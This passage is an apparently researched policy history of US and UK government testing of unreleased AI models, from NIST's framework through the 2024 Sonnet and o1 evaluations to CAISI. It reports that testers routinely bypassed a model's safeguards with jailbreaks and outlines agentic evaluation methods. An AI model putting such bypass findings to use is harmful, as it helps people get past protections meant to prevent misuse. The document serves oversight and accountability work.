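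NIST also had a recent success with AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in January 2023. Congress had told NIST to write this voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI systems, as TIME recounts in its profile of Tabassi, who led the project. The framework sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for an AI system, identify what could go wrong, measure those risks and decide what to do about them. More than 240 organisations contributed, and NIST received about 660 sets of comments. The framework was much less specific about how to measure a risk, such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, and the White House wanted the institute to supply that detail.

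NIST had run its own tests in other fields, and Tabassi gave face recognition as an example. Developers volunteer their algorithms, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. This is a good precedent for direct government testing without regulatory powers, but such testing depends on companies wanting a score. A firm that hopes to sell face recognition to a border agency has an obvious reason to take part, while OpenAI could sell ChatGPT without a NIST score.

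Supporters of the choice valued NIST's independence. Rumman Chowdhury, whose non-profit Humane Intelligence had helped to run the DEF CON event, told VentureBeat that NIST was "sort of the adults in the room" on standards. She said its staff were government employees rather than political appointees, and so were not at the whims of whoever held power. Her description fit NIST better than the new institute inside it. In February 2025, the Trump administration was planning layoffs while most of the institute's staff were still in their probationary period, which might end the institute, according to Fortune (2025).

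NIST's lack of enforcement powers also helped it work with industry. A developer could tell NIST about a weakness in its model without handing the evidence directly to an agency that might fine it. Companies that had volunteered for red teaming in July were more likely to share methods and staff with a standards body than with a regulator. But developers could ignore NIST guidance they disliked.

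The White House said that regulators elsewhere in government would use the institute's guidance when they considered rules and enforcement on issues such as watermarking, content authentication, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy. Its examples didn't include weapons or cyberattacks, and no federal regulator had general authority over frontier models. The guidance was therefore least likely to become binding for the dangers that pre-deployment testing was mainly meant to find.

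The institute's scope was also very broad. Harris wanted "AI safety" to cover everything from AI-designed bioweapons to a faulty algorithm that removes a pensioner from a healthcare plan. NIST had some of the skills for this, but it planned to work with other agencies on evaluating dangerous capabilities and building testbeds.

### Ten million dollars

NIST had roughly 3,400 employees and an annual budget of about $1.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024), but few of those employees worked on AI. Tabassi told the Associated Press that the AI team had "more than a dozen people" and was growing. The same team had to meet the order's July deadline for guidelines, which Tabassi had called "almost impossible" at a conference in December.

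The administration had announced the institute without a budget. In January 2024 two Republican and two Democratic senators asked their colleagues for $10 million to set it up. The money would pay for experts in red teaming, faster work on test environments and joint research with outsiders, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NIST's budget, told Axios (2024) that $10 million was "a reasonable start". Carl Holshouser of TechNet, a technology industry group, called it "inadequate". The sum was about a seventh of Heim and Koessler's estimate for renting the chips for one training run at the order's threshold.

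Congress included the sum in its spending bill in March, and the senators welcomed it as "initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Senate Democrats were more exact in announcing "up to" $10 million. This was not extra money for NIST. According to Szakal (2024), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by the acting head of its programme office, NIST would take the $10 million from its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut:

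| NIST budget, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programmes | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Local projects chosen by Congress | 394.8 | 303.0 | none |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

More than half of the cut came from local projects for which NIST only passes on the money, so the fall in the total makes the cut look worse than it was. But research lost $33 million, over three times the most that the institute could receive. AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reports that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May that the agency had frozen hiring and taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers. This was a bad time to build a team that could compete with AI companies for staff. For 2025 the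 administration asked for a further $47.7 million for AI at NIST, including the institute, which suggests that it didn't think $10 million was enough either.

### The consortium

With so few staff, the institute needed outsiders to do much of the work. On 2 November 2023, NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and other public bodies to join a consortium, which it described as "a core element" of the institute (NIST, 2023). NIST's formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists nine areas of work, including benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, guidance on red teaming, workforce skills and the study of how people make sense of AI.

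Applicants first sent a letter describing what they could offer. Those NIST selected then had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results with an outside partner. Members could contribute expertise, models, data, software products, computing facilities or meeting space. A developer could therefore join without providing a model for others to study, for example by sending a specialist in workforce training instead.

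In the notice, NIST did not ask members to submit models before release, let government staff test them, follow the resulting guidelines or delay a launch if a test went badly. The notice mentioned evaluating "test systems and prototypes", but the purpose was to improve methods of measurement.

NIST received more than 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members. xAI did not sign up, but VentureBeat named Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the members, and Fortune's later account adds Apple and Meta.

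The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* describes the consortium as the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". But those teams still worked for the consortium's members, and the institute couldn't send Google's red teamers to examine an unreleased OpenAI model.

The membership also meant that AI companies would help to design the tests for their own products. Tabassi defended this by saying that NIST consulted widely but was the "ultimate" author of whatever it published. Final authorship protects the published text from company influence more than it protects the choice of what to test, because developers know most about how frontier models fail and NIST would depend on what they chose to share.

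The consortium outlasted the policy that created it, and by May 2026 it had brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST (2026) renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, dropping "safety" from the title, and revised its research.

### The first leaders

Raimondo named the institute's first leaders on 7 February 2024, the day before the consortium's launch. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, came from the White House, where she had advised Biden on economic policy and worked on the executive order. Tabassi became chief technology officer. Kelly was close to the president and Tabassi knew NIST, but having a director from Biden's staff made the institute look more political than the career civil service that Chowdhury had praised.

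The institute's role in testing became clearer when its leaders were appointed, three months after the announcement. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, Kelly described a mandate to "develop guidelines, evaluate models, and pursue fundamental research", though Kelly's first priority was the work that the executive order had assigned to NIST. Tabassi's duties included helping to evaluate advanced language models. In April Raimondo added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had founded ARC, the non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release.

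When Kelly took the job, Congress had not approved any money for the institute, and no developer had agreed to let it test an unreleased model. NIST announced the first such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

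## The United Kingdom's promise of direct access to models

The British government sought direct access, meaning that its own staff would test companies' models. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Two months later the prime minister said that three companies would open their models to British researchers, and in November a new AI Safety Institute took over the work. Parliament never passed a law to support these efforts. Companies gave access when they chose to, and in September 2026 the White House asked two of them to delay Britain's access.

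### "Early or priority access"

On 12 June 2023, nearly six weeks before the White House commitments, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened London Tech Week by announcing that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", according to the transcript in OODA Loop. Sunak said this would help to build better evaluations.

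Sunak's wording was loose enough that a company could supply either "early" or "priority" access. "Early" suggests that researchers would get a model before the public did, but "priority" might mean only that they would be near the front of the queue, perhaps for a model already on sale. Sunak didn't specify which models he meant, how long before release the researchers would see them, or what they could do with them.

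By September the description of this access had changed. The body, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), wrote in its first progress report that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that its researchers would face no constraint on their evaluations. "Deep" refers to what a tester can do with a model, such as fine-tune it or examine its internals, and the Taskforce was arranging computing power for both.

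A good pre-deployment test needs both early and deep access to a model, and it isn't clear that the companies had promised both. ARC, the non-profit that tested GPT-4, had early access but couldn't fine-tune the model. If OpenAI had instead allowed fine-tuning a month after the launch, ARC would have had deeper access too late to influence the release.

### Building a team

Even full access would have been little use to the British government in the spring of 2023, because it had almost nobody who could test a frontier model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the Taskforce, employed about 1,500 people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join, was the only frontier AI researcher among them when Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived as the Taskforce's chair in June.

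Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience, compared with Rajkumar's three. This is an odd measure because it doesn't distinguish many beginners from a few veterans. Hogarth gave a more useful number to a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that the Taskforce had ten people with real frontier expertise, from PhD level to professor. Hogarth said such people could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

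ARC's evaluations team also agreed to help the Taskforce assess risks just beyond the current frontier, and the security firm Trail of Bits agreed to study how AI might affect cyberattacks. The Taskforce's advisory board included AI researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio and ARC's founder Paul Christiano, and national security officials, such as Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

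Committee members wondered whether this was the right mix. Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and worried that AI researchers alone could not build useful safeguards. Hogarth answered that the Taskforce had to start somewhere and the possible harm from cyber and biological attacks made national security the first priority.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought people were paying a lot of attention to quite a small investment. He said the £100 million was spread over five years, while the UK's main public research funder spent about £7 billion a year. On that basis, the Taskforce had about £20 million a year, still more than twice the $10 million that Congress would allow the US institute for 2024.

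### The argument about homework

Hogarth argued for government testing because companies should not be "marking their own homework". He told the peers that OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort" to assess GPT-4 and that DeepMind had done similar work on AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein shapes. But he thought letting companies assess their own models was untenable for a technology this powerful. The Taskforce's progress report called for a "neutral third party" to develop the evaluations.

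A company with a conflict of interest could have its models tested by an independent laboratory rather than a government, as OpenAI had partly done with ARC, although the company would then choose the laboratory and set the terms. Governments have conflicts too. Britain wanted to attract AI companies as well as check them, and Hogarth had invested in several. He told the committee that he had reviewed every investment with the department's most senior official and was selling those that conflicted with the role.

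Hogarth also argued that a government team could bring AI companies together with people who had spent their careers defending Britain from cyber and biological attacks. The companies had been trying to work out the national security implications of their own software, while these specialists worked elsewhere. Specialists who know what stops most would-be attackers from making a pathogen, for example, are better placed to judge whether a chatbot's advice would get an attacker past that obstacle. A private tester would struggle to recruit such people, and much of what they know is secret.

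### What access existed before the summit

The Taskforce had staff and a promise of access by September, but there is little sign that it had unreleased models. The phrase "have already committed to giving" describes something still to come. Hogarth told the Lords that the team "can start to mark the homework" by running evaluations, but he did not say during the hearing that a company had supplied a model, and none of the peers asked whether one had.

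The second progress report (Hogarth, 2023) came out on 30 October, two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's summary of it, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, lists a research team that had tripled in size, 11 partner organisations, help with a new supercomputer in Bristol, and research to show at the summit. The summary doesn't mention access to models. The Taskforce demonstrated risks from frontier AI to the delegates, but it could have prepared the demonstrations with publicly available models.

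Companies may have given some access in confidence, since they don't like to reveal what they are about to release. But the only public evidence from the first five months is the government's own descriptions of a promise.

### Three accounts of Bletchley

On 2 November, the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies met to discuss testing. Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute, the Taskforce's permanent successor, whose first task was to have evaluations ready for the models due in 2024. The government then issued three texts that week describing what the companies had agreed, each more definite than the last.

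| Text | Date | What the companies did, in its words |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's statement | 2 November | "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests |
| Press release | 2 November | "agreed a ground-breaking plan" on testing |
| Statement to Parliament | 9 November | "agreed that they would support" independent testing |

The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the most cautious. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. The companies include xAI and the French developer Mistral, neither of which had signed the White House commitments. China had signed the summit's general declaration but is not on the list.

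Most of the statement concerns governments. They recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", planned to invest in their own ability to test, and intended to share results where they could safely do so. The tests should take place before and after deployment. Developers had a responsibility to test their own models and fix the problems. All parties expressed a "shared ambition" to work together to put this into practice.

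The text does not commit any company to submitting a particular model, set a minimum testing period, or require companies to wait for the results. The governments' role is to make sure external evaluations happen, which they can do by asking a private laboratory to run them rather than testing models themselves.

The statement also divides the work by country in a way that favours the United States. Each government's role covers frontier models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies present were American. A government where a model is only deployed is still responsible for protecting its citizens, but the statement doesn't give it a right to test the model. Britain could read the text as support for cooperation, but the United States had the better claim to examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model.

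The UK government's press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described the shared ambition as an agreement. Sunak called it "historic" and said that governments and companies would work together to test models before and after release. He also said that, until then, only the developers had tested the safety of new models. That was wrong, since the Taskforce's own September report mentioned ARC's work for OpenAI and Anthropic. The release quotes the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, welcoming the institute. Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither offered it access to a model.

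The government made the firmest claim a week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It reported that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the institute to allow pre-deployment testing. These commitments are close to a promise of direct access, although the statement doesn't name the companies that made them.

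Ministers may have had private assurances that went beyond the chair's statement. They are not supposed to mislead Parliament, so the word "commitments" deserves some weight. But the chair's statement was written on behalf of everyone in the room, and its wording is probably about as far as they would all go in public. Looking back in 2024, the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said more mildly that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations", which could include giving advice on test design.

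The differences matter when a company releases a model without showing it to the institute, as Anthropic did four months after the summit. Under the statement to Parliament, such a company has broken its word if it was one of the unnamed companies, while under the chair's statement it has fallen short of an ambition but broken no specific promise.

### Who gave access in 2024

In February 2024 the institute was testing models already on the market and had access to Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were meanwhile pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk.

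A company planning a launch needs to know whether testing will take three days or three months, and the Bletchley texts didn't settle this. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the institute considered risky. The institute could tell the developer about a flaw and hope that it acted.

In April *Politico* reported that London-based Google DeepMind was the only leading laboratory to have allowed testing before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 in March without letting the institute test it first. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither had granted access.

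Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that the company was working with the institute. One difficulty is that testers want a stable version of a model for several weeks, while developers keep changing it until shortly before launch. But Google DeepMind had apparently managed to share a model, so such difficulties are a more plausible reason for delaying access than for refusing it.

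Meta objected on principle. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, said that companies couldn't be "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. In early 2024 this was a weak excuse for refusing Britain, which had one of very few bodies able to do the work. The argument has since become stronger. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries had set up similar organisations by November 2026. A developer could hardly give all of them several weeks with every model.

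Governments could ease this burden by sharing results, as the chair's statement had proposed. One country would test a model and tell the others what it found. But if only one government tested an American model, it would presumably be the American one, and Britain would again have to rely on someone else's report.

*Politico*'s account may have been incomplete. People at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, privately told one outside observer that the article was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. The observer also heard that secrecy about unreleased models made it difficult to say more. This is second-hand, but it points to a lasting problem with voluntary access. If a company and the institute both keep quiet about a test, outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise.

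Access improved later in 2024, when the UK and US institutes began testing some unreleased models together. By September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were focused on "building cosier relationships with testing bodies", according to *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025). By then, critics had turned their attention to Google DeepMind, which had the best record a year earlier.

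### When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro

After releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google at first would not say whether it had given the model to any government. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter complaining that releasing the model without details of safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron.

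Google told *Fortune* that its models undergo checks by the UK institute and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", which sounded like a denial. *Time* then established that Google DeepMind had not given the institute access before deployment, though a spokesperson told the magazine that the company did share the model with the institute. Both statements can be true if Google shared the model after its public release. The institute's check came too late for its findings to affect the first release.

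Google had labelled the March version "experimental", so it could argue that the real release came later and that the institute saw the model before then. Hersey reported concern that Google DeepMind was failing to keep its voluntary commitments through "a novel way to release new models", which seems to refer to this use of the label. But the label makes no difference to the risk, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro had been able to help someone plan a biological attack, that person could have used the experimental version in March.

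Whether this broke a promise from Bletchley depends on which account one follows. The Bletchley chair's statement called for tests before and after deployment, and Google had provided for only one of them, but the statement contained no promise by Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro or any other model. Ministers told Parliament of "commitments" on pre-deployment testing, and their account would support a much stronger complaint. The signatories of the open letter relied on neither account and instead accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company had signed publicly at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

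### Washington asks to go first

Until 2026 the institute's difficulties were with companies. That summer the US government showed that it could also cut off access. In June it imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Department of Commerce was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions.

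Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute. The company offered the model, designed for cybersecurity and life sciences, only to approved organisations in the United States. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

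Both Kelly and Jones described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. If *Politico* was right about Claude 3, it was the second time, and their description seems to reflect how routine the testing had become in between.

On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

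A senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with allies. Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, quotes the official's reason for going first, "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Reuters put the request in the context of White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

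The security argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to everyone who runs that software, and a government might reasonably want to start repairing its own networks before more people get the model. But the UK institute belonged to a close ally and had nearly three years of testing experience, and British networks run much of the same software. Delaying its tests also delayed any warning it could give the developer or Washington.

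The request concerned the order of testing, so it didn't rule out British tests before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September, and the US government may have tested it first. Going second risks leaving the UK institute too little time. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and the US tests take five, the institute gets one week. If the US tests overrun by a week, it gets none.

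The request was also hard to fault under the Bletchley chair's statement, which gave each government a role in evaluating models developed in its own country. Mythos 5.1 was an American model that only American organisations could use. Britain could not cite its responsibility for models deployed in the UK, because Anthropic hadn't deployed Mythos 5.1 there.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was longer for Anthropic's models, because Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days earlier and could no longer be tested before release.

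The reversal allowed the institute to receive models, but as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to make companies share them and would need legislation to get it. They conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI developers and their systems are doing.

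A British law would solve only part of the problem. Parliament could require companies to submit models before offering them in the UK, which would give developers that wanted British customers a strong reason to comply. The law would do little about a model that its developer wasn't offering there, such as Mythos 5.1. It would also conflict with American law if the United States brought back its June restrictions, which would forbid companies to hand over the models Britain required. Companies would probably respond by keeping those models out of Britain.

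### What the institute tests now

Britain renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it remains part of the science department. According to Koopman, its staff check models before release mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or helping someone create a biological threat. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has published its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use.

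The AI Security Institute can do some of its work without anyone's permission, because it can download any model whose developer publishes the weights. The drawback is that everyone else can also download the model from the day its weights are published. The institute compared the cyber capabilities of open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

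This result affects the value of early access to closed models. If the institute finds that an unreleased American model can break into a certain kind of network, British defenders may have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar skills. A 40-day delay would use up a fifth to a third of that time.

The institute also studies how chatbots persuade people, has published large experiments on the subject in the journal *Science*, and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. In late November 2026, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

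## US government testing of unreleased models, from the 2024 agreements to the 2026 order

On 29 August 2024, almost ten months after Harris announced the US institute while in London, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute examine their models before release. Staff from the US and UK institutes tested two unreleased models that autumn and published the results. Over the next two years, the Trump administration kept the testing voluntary but narrowed its purpose and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the central role. By late 2026 the US institute had stopped publishing its reports.

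### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

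The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If OpenAI had decided that a new model wasn't "major", or that the launch date left no time for outside testing, the institute could have objected but could not have required a test. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no right to fine-tune a model and no duty to wait for the results.

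The agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover some frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Meta had no agreement, although it had said its main relationship was with the US institute.

Even so, this was the first time US government staff could test unreleased models themselves. In the July 2023 commitments, companies had promised to publish reports on their own tests, and the October 2023 order had required some developers to send the government their results.

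### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first model tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. The two institutes ran separate tests covering four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They also ran similar tests on the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those three models were already public, so the comparison gave a rough idea of what abilities the new model would add.

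Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a program that works through a task in steps. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes described the procedure in their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model replies with its reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software runs the command on an isolated computer, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next step. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of steps.

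To test cyberattack skills, the US institute used 40 public "capture the flag" problems, in which the player must break into a system or decode a file to find hidden text. The UK institute used 47 problems, including 32 private ones it developed itself. Private problems are useful because a model may have seen the public ones, with their solutions, during training.

In biology, the US institute gave the model multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did about as well as the older models and, in most categories, much worse than human experts. When the testers connected it to bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

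The clearest finding was that testers could bypass the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer a request it should refuse. Most of the public jailbreaks that the US institute tried worked. The UK institute added some of its own and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards it tested. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, these results matched earlier research on other AI systems.

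Anthropic had the institutes' initial findings before the launch and released the model anyway. The decision may well have been reasonable, because weak safeguards matter less in a model that can't do much harm, and the capability results were mostly unalarming. NIST also noted that safeguards inside the model aren't a company's only defence against misuse. But two governments had found that people could easily get around the model's safeguards, and under the arrangement the company alone decided what to do about it.

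### Testing o1

The second model the institutes tested was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. This time they tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not its safeguards. They could hardly have judged the safeguards fairly, because the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

That version also had trouble using tools and often formatted its answers wrongly. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described how staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Staff then ran the full set of tests, found that some faults remained, made more repairs and ran everything again. ARC had faced a similar problem with GPT-4 in 2022, when its testers corrected the model's mistakes by hand. In both cases, the testers couldn't be sure how much better a repaired version would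 do.

The US institute had help from other parts of government. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read records of the model's attempts at the hacking problems and judged how realistic the problems were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In 2023, Ian Hogarth had claimed that this kind of help was the advantage of government testing.

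These were the main scores, each next to that of the best comparison model in the same exercise:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 hacking problems | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking problems | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
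| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The technical report gives o1's score on the apprentice problems as 46%, but NIST's summary gives 36%. The technical report is probably right, because 36% was Sonnet's score a month earlier and someone may have copied it by mistake. With either score, o1 was no better at these problems than a model the public already had.

o1 stood out only on the US hacking problems. It solved 18 of the 40, including three in cryptography that none of the other models could solve. The other 15 were problems that at least one older model had also solved. The institutes counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. This is a sensible rule for hacking, where an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. On a typical single attempt, o1 solved 35%, against 30% for the best of the others.

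### How much the scores could show

Small gaps in the table mean very little. Sonnet's 32.5% is 13 problems out of 40, and the 35% score that beat it is 14. The institutes reported a standard error with each score, which estimates how much the score might change with a different set of similar problems. For 13 successes in 40, the standard error is roughly the square root of 0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40, or about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.5-point gap between the two scores.

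The testers' methods may have mattered even more. In the November report, no model scored above 36% on the UK's apprentice problems, but in December an older model scored 46% on a suite of the same size and make-up. In general reasoning, Sonnet led with 47% in November, but the best of the older models scored 58% in December. The UK institute may have left the best older model out of its November tests. If not, the testers had become better at getting results out of the same models, and the improvement was larger than most of the differences between models in the table.

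The institutes warned that users would probably find techniques that the testers had missed, because users have much more time. The institutes had also spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks, so the scores could understate what a determined attacker might achieve. They had adapted their agents to Sonnet, which made comparisons with OpenAI's models less reliable. NIST's two summaries give the length of access only as a "limited period".

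The institutes wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that either model was safe or fit for release. This disclaimer is odd for a pre-deployment test but fair, because the institutes had measured only a few abilities in unfinished models. To judge whether a release was safe, they would also have needed to know who would use the model, what other protections the company had, and how much risk was acceptable, a decision no law had given them.

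The two governments published their findings on Sonnet four weeks after its release and those on o1 13 days after. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its own report on o1 but did not include the results. The governments' findings were more detailed than anything the US government had published about a company's red teaming under the reporting duty.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Two days after Anthropic released Sonnet, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Within 180 days, the institute was to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation".

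Those tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts without human direction, or build other models that could do such things. The institute would send the results to the developer and the president's national security adviser. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on what it had found, whether the problems needed fixing and whether the fixes worked. The memorandum did not require it to publish anything.

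The o1 tests would count towards the target of two, but Sonnet's may not, because they ended before Biden signed. The difference hardly matters, since the institute only had to "pursue" tests and no company had to agree to them.

The more ambitious instructions went to other agencies. The memorandum divided the work by secrecy. The institute led unclassified tests, while agencies with access to secret information would build their own classified ones:

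- **Cyberattacks.** The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with offensive operations, in coordination with the institute.
- **Nuclear and radiological weapons.** The Department of Energy had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, the department would test versions that it had fine-tuned or otherwise modified to bring out more ability.
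- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Several agencies would draw up a plan for classified tests, with safeguards so that nobody mistook the tests for weapons research.

The nuclear programme came closest to the deep access that testers had wanted since GPT-4. Officials were to work out the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into government facilities, where staff would not depend on a connection to the developer's servers. Handing over a model would still have been voluntary.

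Nearly all these deadlines fell after Trump took office. The NSA's was 21 February 2025, the institute's was 22 April, and the first annual report was due on 21 July.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The institute survived the change of president, but on 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

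Much of the testing role stayed the same: CAISI would remain inside NIST, act as industry's main contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. But the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's memorandum had covered those three and the risk of a system acting on its own, and had also asked for tests of discrimination, privacy and free expression where appropriate. The 2025 list includes none of these additional subjects. The wording doesn't exclude them, but staff at a small agency would have had little reason to spend time on them.

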